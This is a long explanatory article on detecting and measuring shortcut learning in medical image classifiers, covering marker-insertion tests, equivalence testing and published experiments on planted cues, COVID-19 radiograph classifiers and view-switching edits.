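Predictions can shift enough to upset a fixed threshold while AUC holds up, and the best example involves scanners and breast cancer. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on mammograms from one manufacturer's scanner. On another manufacturer's scanner AUC held up, but Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. They then matched the new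 scanner's scores to the old distribution, without retraining the network or using any diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. On two further scanners, sensitivity and specificity had also moved away from their intended balance, but correcting this barely changed the index because one had risen about as much as the other had fallen. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer.

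Xing and colleagues directly compared AUC with the effect of an edit. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on ten sets of radiographs. The cue was the view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front), and it predicted fluid more strongly in each successive set. The test images had the same link between view and fluid. AUC on the unedited images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, but when a generative model switched the view, the share of predictions that crossed the 0.5 threshold rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest. Some of the 11% may also reflect reliance on the view, because even in the set labelled as unbiased, fluid was present in 9.9% of images from one view and 17.9% from the other.

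The control edits mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly or changed their brightness and colour. These edits changed about the same share of predictions at every level, so the networks had not simply become more sensitive to disturbances in general. But the control did not use the generator, so it cannot measure the traces the generator leaves.

Those traces affect how the AUC on the edited images should be interpreted. Switching the view on every image turns a mostly aligned test set into a mostly conflicting one. In a second experiment, with the strongest link, AUC fell from 0.703 on the original images to 0.531 on the edited ones, close to chance. With the weakest link, it fell from 0.841 to 0.748, a drop about half as large. Perhaps half of the drop at the strongest link therefore comes from the editing, or from a weak reliance that was there from the start.

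### How precise is the result?

In a real test, the shift varies from image to image, and the tester wants to know how far the average might be from its true value. Comparing each image with its own edited version helps greatly. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the standard deviation of the differences between paired measurements as

SD of the shift = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × *r* × SD₁ × SD₂)

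where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the logits before and after the edit and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose both standard deviations are 2 and the correlation is 0.92, because patients with high scores before the edit still have high scores after it. The shift then has a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 patients, the standard error of the mean shift is 0.8/√100 = 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.16 either side of the mean. If the tester had instead compared 100 marked patients with 100 different unmarked ones, the interval would extend 0.55 either side. Matching the paired precision would take more than twelve times as many patients in each group.

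The calculation assumes that each shift is an independent piece of evidence. Three radiographs of the same patient are not independent, because they share the same anatomy, often the same tubes and wires, and perhaps the same machine. Three edits of one radiograph with different donor markers are not independent either. Roschewitz and colleagues handled repeat examinations by keeping one at random per participant. Another option is to bootstrap by patient. The tester draws as many patients as the test set contains, at random and allowing repeats, and includes all of a patient's images, in both versions, each time that patient is drawn. The tester then recalculates the mean shift, the flip rate or the AUC, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

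A confidence interval computed by resampling patients does not account for the choice of donor markers. If a tester used only three donors and one had an unusually strong effect, the interval would be no wider. Reporting the shift for each donor separately would show that donor's effect.

The shift also varies between training runs, because networks built by the same method can depend on a marker to different degrees if they start from different random weights or are trained on different patients. In the second experiment by Xing and colleagues, switching the view changed 59% of predictions on average when the link between view and fluid was strongest. The standard deviation was 20 percentage points across five training runs, each with a different split of the patients. Duplicating images of the rarer combinations before training lowered the average to 47%, with a standard deviation of 9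 points. With five runs of each, a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

Whether this variation matters depends on the claim. A hospital testing a finished product has one network and needs to know only how that network behaves. A researcher who claims that a training method reduces reliance on markers has to train several networks with the method and several without it. A confidence interval based on the patients alone would be too narrow for that claim, however many patients there were.

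### No significant shift is not the same as no shift

Suppose the developers retrain the classifier from the example to stop it using the marker, and then test it on 100 patients. After subtracting the sham edit, the mean shift is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A conventional significance test gives *p* = 0.32. This result alone does not show that the marker no longer has an effect.

The 95% confidence interval, however, runs from −0.08 to 0.24. The data are compatible with no shift, but also with a shift of 0.2, which would raise the predicted odds of pneumonia by 22% for every patient with the marker. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true shift were zero. With few patients or noisy measurements they rarely would be, so a classifier can pass a careless test more easily than a careful one.

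Researchers often mistake a non-significant test for a difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test for a difference. Only 23% had set an equivalence margin in advance and used a suitable test.

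An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true shift is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests:

*t*(lower) = (mean shift + Δ) / standard error

*t*(upper) = (mean shift − Δ) / standard error

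With 100 patients and the usual 5% level, the classifier passes only if the first value is above about 1.66 and the second is below about −1.66. For a margin of 0.1, the retrained classifier scores 0.18/0.08 = 2.25 on the first test and −0.02/0.08 = −0.25 on the second. The data rule out a downward shift of 0.1 or more, but not an upward one, so the classifier has not passed.

A confidence interval gives the same answer more simply. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a test at the 5% level succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Here it runs from −0.05 to 0.21, well past the margin of 0.1.

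If the developers test 1,600 patients and find a mean shift of 0.04, again with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.02 and the 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.073. This shift differs significantly from zero (*p* is just under 0.05) but is small enough to pass. Lakens lists this as one of four possible outcomes when the two kinds of test are run together. A shift can be different from zero and too large, as with the original 1.5; different from zero but negligible, as with the 1,600 patients; or negligible and not detectably different from zero. The data can also leave both questions open, as they did with the first 100 patients, and then only more data or less noise can settle them.

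The number of patients needed depends on the margin, Δ. By Lakens's formula, a classifier with a true shift of zero has an 80% chance of passing if the test includes about 8.6 × (SD/Δ)² patients. With a standard deviation (SD) of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, that is about 550 patients. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number to about 2,200.

### When nothing flips

The usual formula for a confidence interval, the Wald formula, understates the uncertainty when a test produces no flips. It puts the 95% limits at 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*) either side of the observed flip rate *f*, so the interval has no width when *f* is 0% or 100%, even though the true rate is still uncertain. Xing and colleagues used this formula, and for one of their editors, which kept the view correct in all 1,000 test images, it gives an accuracy of 1.000 plus or minus 0.000.

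A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making the result too surprising. If 1% of images would flip, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent images is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 images without a flip rule out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, and nothing lower. For the general case, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact upper limit:

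upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 images, this is very close to 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication and might conclude that it never happens. By this rule, the editor with 1,000 successes could still fail on about 0.3% of images.

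The 1% limit also assumes that the images are independent. If the 300 images come from 100 patients and each patient's images tend to behave alike, the limit is closer to 3/100, or 3%. A single flip among 300 independent images raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The flip rate can be low even when the logit shift is large. The original marker, with its full logit shift of 1.5, would cause no flips at a probability threshold of 0.5 if every test image started with a predicted probability below 0.18 or above 0.50. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the flip rate only for patients like those tested, at the threshold used.

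### Choosing a margin

*Conditional equivalence testing* notes that a claim of equivalence means nothing if the equivalence test's margin is too wide, and that a very narrow margin makes equivalence hard to demonstrate even when it holds. The tester also has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a margin can always be found afterward that contains a given confidence interval.

Some fields have conventions for what counts as a small difference. *Conditional equivalence testing* mentions differences of less than 20% when comparing how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, and odds ratios of up to 1.3 in cancer trials. An odds ratio of 1.3 is a logit shift of 0.26, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.57. That figure would be hard to justify for a marker. A new treatment that is slightly worse may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, but patients gain nothing from a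 classifier's dependence on a hospital token.

*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* explains that the margin in a drug trial should be smaller than the established drug's proven advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a drug no better than the placebo might pass. Likewise, the margin in a marker test should be far smaller than the shift before the repair. A margin of 2 would have passed the original classifier, which had a shift of 1.5. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a poor rule for testing a medical product, because the tester with the fewest patients would get the widest margin.

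The most defensible margins start from what happens to patients. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other questions, what the smallest result that would change clinical practice is. For a classifier, that is usually a change in who gets a scan, a treatment or a doctor's attention, so it makes sense to begin with predictions that flip at the threshold the hospital will use.

The choice of threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Flores and colleagues give the formula for the best threshold when the probabilities are well calibrated. In its simplest form, it is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. A threshold of 0.10 therefore implies that missing a pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia, a marker that flips predictions upward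 for 1% of the 900 healthy patients causes nine extra false alarms. If another hospital's marker flips predictions downward for 1% of the 100 sick patients, it causes one missed case, which is equally bad at this threshold. A hospital that would accept at most this much harm from a marker could set a margin of 1% for each group. By the rule of three, showing that a marker stays within this margin would take at least 300 patients with pneumonia and 300 without, with no harmful flips in either group.

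Flips are rare, so a test based on them needs many patients. The tester can instead translate the margin into a logit shift, using the scores of patients at the hospital. Suppose the margin is 1% of healthy patients, and 20% of them have logits spread evenly across the last unit below the threshold. A uniform upward shift of 0.05 would push 1% of healthy patients over the threshold, so 0.05 becomes the margin for the mean shift. At a hospital where only 5% of healthy patients score that close to the threshold, it would take a shift of 0.2 to push 1% over. A logit margin that is safe at one hospital may therefore be too loose at another, even for the same classifier and marker.

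## What happens when researchers plant a marker and then test for it?

When an insertion test finds no shift, the classifier may be ignoring the marker, or the test may have failed, for example because cropping removed the marker. Planting a marker helps researchers distinguish the two. They add a marker to training images so that it correlates with a disease, train a network on those images and then run the test on it. If the test finds no shift, the test is probably faulty. They also test a second network, trained on the same images without the marker, to check whether the editing itself shifts the output.

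Planting a marker doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on it, so researchers need evidence besides the insertion test that the network has learned the marker. One source of evidence is the AUC on new images where the marker is linked to the label in the same way. If this AUC is well above the AUC without the marker, the gain must come from the marker, because nothing else in the images has changed.

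### Five symbols for five findings

In 2022, Palepu and Beam planted symbols in radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. They used a different symbol for each of five findings: a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), an enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. Each image had a 90% chance of receiving symbols. An image that received them had a 90% chance of getting the symbols for all the findings it had, and a 10% chance of getting the symbols for all the findings it did not have. Each symbol therefore appeared on 81% of the images with its finding and 9% of those without it.

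The test set was 234 radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, which three radiologists had labelled by consensus. Palepu and Beam made an aligned and a conflicting version of it for each finding, using only that finding's symbol. These are the AUCs, averaged over the five findings:

| Network | No symbols | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
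| Ordinary, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-text, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

On images without symbols, the first two networks did about equally well, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The network trained with symbols had learned to recognise disease in the lungs, but the presence of a symbol almost entirely overrode this. An AUC of 0.001 means that in nearly every pair, the patient with the symbol but not the finding scored higher than the patient with the finding. AUC doesn't measure how far the symbol shifted the scores, because it can't fall much further once the symbol outweighs every difference between the patients.

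With 234 test images and one training run of each kind, small differences in the table, such as 0.866 against 0.872, could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 0.001 is far too large for that.

### Training further without the symbols

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on new data. Palepu and Beam fine-tuned their networks on a random 1% of CheXpert's training images (roughly 2,200), none of which had symbols. After 100 passes through these images, the ordinary network still had an AUC of 0.992 on the aligned sets and 0.012 on the conflicting ones. Its AUC on images without symbols dropped from 0.872 to 0.814, mostly because its AUC for atelectasis fell from 0.867 to 0.638.

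The reliance probably survived because training changes a network only where that improves its predictions on the training images. No image in the new set had a symbol, so responding strongly to symbols didn't make those predictions worse. Similarly, if a team fine-tunes a classifier at a new hospital that never uses the old token, the classifier could keep responding to that token.

The image-text network used a method called CLIP to learn to match radiographs with their written reports. To classify an image, Palepu and Beam compared it with the average of 50 reports for each finding. Before fine-tuning, the network had an AUC of only 0.165 on the conflicting sets, although they had expected it to resist the symbols because the reports don't mention them. The symbols still helped with the matching because they revealed findings that the reports describe.

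Fine-tuning raised that to 0.648, and Palepu and Beam conclude that learning from text makes a network forget shortcuts faster. But the comparison is not quite fair, because they gave the image-text network a new output layer, which learned only from images without symbols, while the ordinary network kept the one it had learned from images with symbols. Some of the recovery may come from the new layer, which they could have tested by giving the ordinary network a new one too.

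Palepu and Beam caution that the fine-tuned image-text network still failed almost half the time on conflicting images (by AUC, it put about 35% of the pairs in the wrong order) and that its features may not be clinically relevant. Later work by Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) also gives reason for caution. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* tested six widely used image-text models, and all did worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain.

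### Using insertion to check explanation maps

Explanation maps, such as the heatmaps Zech published, are attractive because researchers can make them without editing the image or guessing the cue beforehand. Planting markers let researchers check whether the maps highlight a cue that the network is known to use.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert radiographs. They planted one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area that hid part of the lower image. The cue appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart and never on the others. On test images with the same proportion of cues, AUC rose with that proportion and was almost 1 at 100%, so the classifiers had learned to use the cues.

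Even at 20%, every image with the tag showed an enlarged heart. Raising the percentage put the tag on more patients' images but did not make it a more reliable sign of the condition.

To judge the maps, Sun and colleagues compared predictions with and without the cue and kept up to 100 images whose predicted class changed. On these images the cue had made the difference, so a good map should highlight it. They gave each method two scores:

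confounder sensitivity = (cue pixels among the 10% of pixels ranked highest by the map) / (all cue pixels)

explanation NCC = correlation between the map with the cue and the map without it

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the map's top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A map that ranked pixels at random would average 0.1. The normalised cross-correlation (NCC) between the maps before and after the prediction flips should be low, because a map that stays the same doesn't show what caused the flip.

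SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP hides patches of the image in various combinations and measures how the output changes, much like an insertion test. It found the tag extremely well but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because a single patch can cover a small tag but not a long line. Attri-Net is a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then computes its prediction from that map. It had the best balance across the three cues, and only its maps showed the lines in a way people could interpret.

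Gradient-based methods, which estimate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, did poorly. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, had similar sensitivity scores whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on the tag, so researchers could not use its maps to detect that reliance.

Some results at 100% are missing because the selection rule required an image's prediction to flip, and none did. This is odd, since the near-perfect AUC shows that these classifiers relied heavily on the cue. But a large logit shift need not flip a prediction, so the rule can exclude the classifiers that depend most on a marker. Selecting images by the size of their logit shift would avoid this. The rule is also a problem at 0%, where Sun and colleagues expected a perfect map to ignore the cue. Any image selected there had flipped because of the edit, so a map that highlighted the edited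 area might have been right.

A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on images of enlarged hearts and tried to keep the classifier from relying on that text by guiding its attribution maps during training.

### When nobody knows which cue to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already asked whether explanations help someone who, unlike Sun and colleagues, does not know where the tag is. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five age groups by bone development and added the hospital tag MGH to the images of children in the pre-puberty group. In other versions the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They ran similar experiments on knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

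They used insertion to determine which networks relied on a cue. They took images that had no tag and that the network did not class as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured the share that switched to pre-puberty. They call this flip rate the spurious score. A network that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and one that scored below 0.1 for every cue and age group counted as normal. The wide gap between these thresholds suits an experiment, but 0.1 would be a poor standard for a medical product, because a classifier that changed its answer for 9% of such patients when a tag appeared would pass as normal.

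Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanation maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. On the hand radiographs, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag. They still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks shown the same tagged images. The maps often highlighted a tag that had little effect when inserted. Guided Backpropagation was the best of the four at finding a tag that mattered, but also the most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably detected when a network relied on the blurred background.

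A different method, TCAV, did better on false alarms. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class responds to that concept. It detected reliance on the tag, but only if the user thought to test for tags. Testing anatomical concepts such as the wrist did not reveal the problem. An insertion test is limited in the same way, because it can only detect reliance on a marker that the researcher thought to insert.

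Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Among those who saw explanations but had no warning about possible cues, it was 3 for every method. With a warning, the median stayed at 3 for gradient maps but fell to 2 for TCAV, the only condition in which people tended to reject the classifier. Radiologists looking at radiographs might do better, though they might also pay less attention to a tag because they see tags so often.

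Later methods try to avoid relying on a person to inspect images one at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, pool the maps from a whole test set and compare them with maps from a network trained to predict the suspected cue. In their radiograph experiment, that cue was the patient's sex. The user still has to suspect a cue and have it recorded for the training images. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted a timestamp in endoscopy images to test methods that search for unknown shortcuts by grouping similar explanations.

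Interpretability tools can identify a shortcut but, according to *RoentMod*, cannot quantify its effect on performance. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) shows how widely a shortcut's effect can differ from the attention it receives. The study examined networks that divide an image into patches and weight them using components called attention heads. In 123 of 200 radiographs from a COVID-19 collection, one head concentrated on the corner where hospital text often appears. Erasing the text and filling the gap shifted some of the head's attention to the lungs.

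When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a disease classifier, however, predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where the head focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the classifier does rely on the text, but that this reliance is spread across more heads and tests of the output cannot detect it. A simpler explanation is that the classifier attends to the text without using it. The head already behaved this way in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which cannot have learned any link between hospital text and disease. Comparing the classifier's predictions with and without the text would test this directly.

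### What happens when the link is weaker

Most of the early experiments used very strong links between cue and disease. Newer ones vary the strength. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted a small square, meant to imitate hospital tags and medical devices, in 2,914 CheXpert images, half of which showed a collapsed lung. In the test images, the square was equally common with and without the disease. They measured how much the network's sensitivity differed between patients whose image had the square and patients whose image did not:

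| Strength of the link in training | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| No square | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.991 |

A difference of 1.000 means that the network detected every collapsed lung with a square and none without one. At 75%, the difference was less than half as big, but still large. Varying the square's position further reduced the network's reliance on it, which matters because real markers also vary in position. These figures compare different patients, so they are less precise than an insertion test on the same images would be.

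The strength of the link also mattered in studies of other cues. Xing and colleagues found this when they strengthened the link between the X-ray view and fluid around the lungs. Müller and Berens (2026) found the same in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, using the patient's sex as the cue on chest radiographs.

### How closely planted markers resemble hospital data

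Palepu and Beam thought the links they planted between cue and disease were probably stronger than those in a typical dataset. One way to check is to compare odds ratios, which show how many times higher the odds of disease are with the cue than without it. For one symbol, the ratio is (81/19)/(9/91), or about 43. The same calculation works for the hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared, with the hospital as the cue. The last column gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the cue.

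| Cue and finding | Odds ratio | AUC of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tag on 20% of enlarged hearts, never on others | Infinite | 0.60 |
| Planted tag on 80% of enlarged hearts, never on others | Infinite | 0.90 |
| One planted symbol and its finding | 43 | 0.86 |
| Mount Sinai or NIH, pneumonia | 43 | 0.86 |
| Mount Sinai or NIH, fluid around the lungs | 6.3 | 0.70 |
| Mount Sinai or NIH, emphysema | 1.4 | 0.53 |
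| Mount Sinai ward or emergency department, pneumonia | 1.4 | 0.51 |

Each symbol on its own was no more informative than the hospital was about pneumonia. Links this strong can occur when a team pools data from very different hospitals. But the links between the same two hospitals and other findings are much weaker, and the link between department and pneumonia within Mount Sinai is weaker still.

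An odds ratio of 43 is also too small to explain the AUC of 0.001. A network that gave the symbol that much weight would still order about 30% of the conflicting pairs correctly, assuming that its scores without symbols follow bell curves. The network probably gave the symbol more weight because it was trained on all five symbols together. In training, an image with a single symbol usually came from a patient with only that finding. It could also have come from a wrongly marked patient with the other four findings, but such images must have been much rarer if findings that a report didn't mention counted as absent. A lone symbol was therefore close to proof of disease, and every marked test image had a lone symbol. Palepu and Beam were right that their links were unusually strong, although the two probabilities of 0.9 don't make this obvious.

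The planted symbol was also simpler than a hospital token because nothing else in the image carried the same information, so removing it removed the shortcut entirely. A hospital token appears alongside many other site cues, and a network may rely on those instead of the token or in addition to it. Success with a planted marker therefore shows that a test can detect a dominant cue, but it is weaker evidence that the test can detect one of several cues that a network uses together.

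A hospital token is also linked to many findings, some positively and others negatively. Lung nodules were labelled in 1.3% of the Mount Sinai images and 5.6% of the NIH images, so a network that made full use of the token would score pneumonia higher and nodules lower on an image with Mount Sinai's token. A tester should therefore check every output, because averaging the signed shifts across diseases could hide the effect.

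The test may be able to detect a network's use of a marker even when the marker is only weakly linked to disease. A network that gave the right weight to the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department would shift its pneumonia logit by about 0.36. The earlier example with 100 patients measured the mean shift to within about 0.16, which would be precise enough to detect this. Researchers could check whether the test works as well in practice by planting a marker with an odds ratio of 1.4, in varied shapes and positions.

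## What have tests on cues found in real radiographs shown?

When researchers plant a marker, they know how strongly it is linked to the disease. In real datasets, the links come from how hospitals work and how teams combine their data, and nobody knows beforehand which ones a classifier has learned. Researchers have tested for several of these links by editing images. They have changed the patient's position, the direction of the X-rays or a medical device more often than the laterality marker, which they have rarely edited.

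### Text markers and shoulders in COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, many teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive radiographs from one collection and negative radiographs from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt classifiers of this kind to find out what they had learned, in a study that appeared in its final form in 2021. DeGrave told Physics World that the teams had published instructions rather than trained networks. The group therefore had to test close copies of the original classifiers, and its results apply to those copies.

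DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific articles and from websites, with 112,120 images from the NIH. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to produce fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other dataset.

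They checked two other explanations for the drop. The first was that large networks are especially prone to learning shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same problem. The second was that the positive images from articles showed clearer disease than the Spanish ones, which had been labelled from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

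Heatmaps often highlighted the laterality markers, along with arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the images from articles. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to make negative images look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, but the marker's contribution can't be separated from that of the other changes. The marker swap measured that contribution directly. In one negative image, it raised the logit by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million.

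DeGrave and colleagues tested the patient's position in a similar way. The shoulders tended to reach the upper border in COVID-19-positive images and sat slightly lower in negative ones. When they moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image into its top corners, the classifier's logit rose by 6.57, which multiplies its predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size, placed in the same corners, raised the logit more. These patches also covered any marker there, so losing a marker cannot explain the difference. But the test used only one image, and its anatomy no longer fitted together after the change.

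The same difference in shoulder position also existed in the Spanish data, so a network could use it in outside testing and still appear to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside images, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that both datasets shared. They did not measure how much came from these shared shortcuts, so "a minority" is a reasonable inference.

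The University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, reported that at least one of the models they examined, COVID-Net, had reached multiple hospitals. It was unclear whether anyone had used it for patient care, and DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically.

In the first dataset, an image's label could be predicted from its source, so the marker swap results can't be used to estimate how a swap would affect a pneumonia classifier trained on images from two hospitals that each have both sick and healthy patients.

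### Switching the direction of the X-rays

The view (front to back or back to front) is a cue in every chest radiograph, and it is harder to edit than a marker. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have front-to-back images. Xing and colleagues used their generator, RadCF, to switch the view on NIH radiographs and counted how often a classifier changed its answer about fluid around the lungs. The share of changed answers rose from 11% to 47% as they strengthened the link between view and fluid in the training images over ten levels.

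The view was a real cue, but the researchers created its link to fluid by choosing which images to include. They made fluid more common in back-to-front images, the opposite of what one would expect in a hospital. The odds ratio between view and fluid was about 2 at the weakest level and about 690 at the strongest. The ratio of 43 for pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH lies between the seventh and eighth levels, so the strongest links in this experiment are much stronger than that real example.

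The rise in flip rate also depends on the decision threshold of 0.5. At the seven weaker levels, fewer than half of the back-to-front training images showed fluid. A network that ignored the lungs and predicted the average rate for each view would therefore never give a probability above 0.5, so switching the view would change none of its answers. At the three strongest levels, switching the view would change all of them. Real networks also use the lungs, so their flip rate rises more gradually. Still, a low flip rate at the weaker levels does not show that the networks made little use of the view. The mean shift in logit would have been more informative.

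Xing and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic, but they report a rank correlation of 0.94 between the level and the flip rate. A rise without exceptions would give 1, so some levels must have been out of order. The overall trend is still clear, and the effect of the control edits stayed flat across the levels, which supports it.

The 11% at the weakest level is harder to interpret. It may reflect some reliance on the view, traces left by the generator, and images in which the edit changed the fluid itself. Xing and colleagues checked for changes to the fluid with separate networks trained to detect it. These networks gave the original answer for only 72.6% of images after RadCF switched the view, compared with 80.7% after it changed the patient's apparent sex and 82.7% after it changed their apparent age.

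The checking networks also make mistakes on real images, with an AUC of 0.86 for back-to-front views and 0.81 for front-to-back ones, so their results don't show that the edit altered the fluid in 27% of patients. The comparison with sex and age suggests that it altered the fluid in fewer cases, perhaps 8 to 10% of images. Even that may be too high, because each view had its own checking network, so switching the view also switched the network.

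A realistic change of view may require some change in how the fluid looks, because fluid collects at the base of the lungs when a patient stands and spreads out behind them when the patient lies down. Replacing a marker in the corner avoids this problem. If the edit altered the fluid about equally often at every level, it would raise all the flip rates but would not produce the increase from 11% to 47%.

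The reported AUCs are hard to reconcile with the design. Xing and colleagues say that they built the link into both the training and test images, and that AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 while reliance on the view grew. But if the test images had the strongest link, a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of 0.96, so networks that relied heavily on the view should have scored about as high. Either the networks used the view much less effectively than they could have, or the link was much weaker in the test images than in the training images. If the link was weaker, the lower AUC at the strong levels was itself a sign of the shortcut, which weakens the claim that ordinary accuracy measures miss it.

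### Training with view-switched copies

The second experiment compared ways of reducing the reliance. It used three of the ten levels and trained networks in four ways: on the original images, with duplicates of the rarer combinations of view and fluid, with randomly altered copies (cropped, rotated, recoloured or partly erased), and with generated copies showing the other view. A different version of the generator made the training copies from the one that made the test edits. These are the shares of predictions that changed when the test switched the view, averaged over five training runs:

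| | Weakest link | Middle level | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid present, front-to-back images | 9.9% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Fluid present, back-to-front images | 17.9% | 39.7% | 81.0% |
| Odds ratio | 2 | 17 | 690 |
| Changed predictions: untreated | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Changed predictions: duplicates | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Changed predictions: random alterations | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
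| Changed predictions: view-switched copies | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

A view-switched copy keeps the original label, so when every training image has one, the view no longer predicts fluid. Where the link between view and fluid was strongest, adding these copies reduced the flip rate from 59.3% to 11.5%. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, supports this result. In untreated networks it fell from 0.703 on real images to 0.531 on edited ones, while in networks trained with the copies it fell only from 0.712 to 0.683. Random alterations did not help, presumably because a cropped or recoloured image still shows the same view.

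Oddly, the duplicates tripled the flip rate at the weakest level. The likely reason is that only 13% of the training images at that level showed fluid, so most predicted probabilities were far below 0.5. Duplicating the rarer combinations makes fluid more common in training, which moves the probabilities closer to the threshold. More of them can then cross it, even if the network relies on the view no more than before.

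Xing and colleagues also compared each network's AUC on front-to-back images with its AUC on back-to-front images. With the strongest link, the gap was 0.084 in untreated networks, 0.071 with view-switched copies and 0.030 with duplicates. The duplicates worked best by this measure, although those networks still changed almost half their answers in the edit test. All the images within a group have the same view, so a network can add a large constant to its scores for that view without changing the AUC in either group. A small gap between groups is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use the cue that separates them.

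The untreated networks had different flip rates in the two experiments. With the strongest link, the rate was 47% in the first and 59.3% in the second, and with the weakest it was 11% and 7.0%. Xing and colleagues do not explain the difference. The treated training sets in the second experiment were twice the size of the original ones, and results varied widely between runs, so the 11.5% should be compared with the 59.3% from the same experiment.

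### Pacemakers, chest drains and added disease

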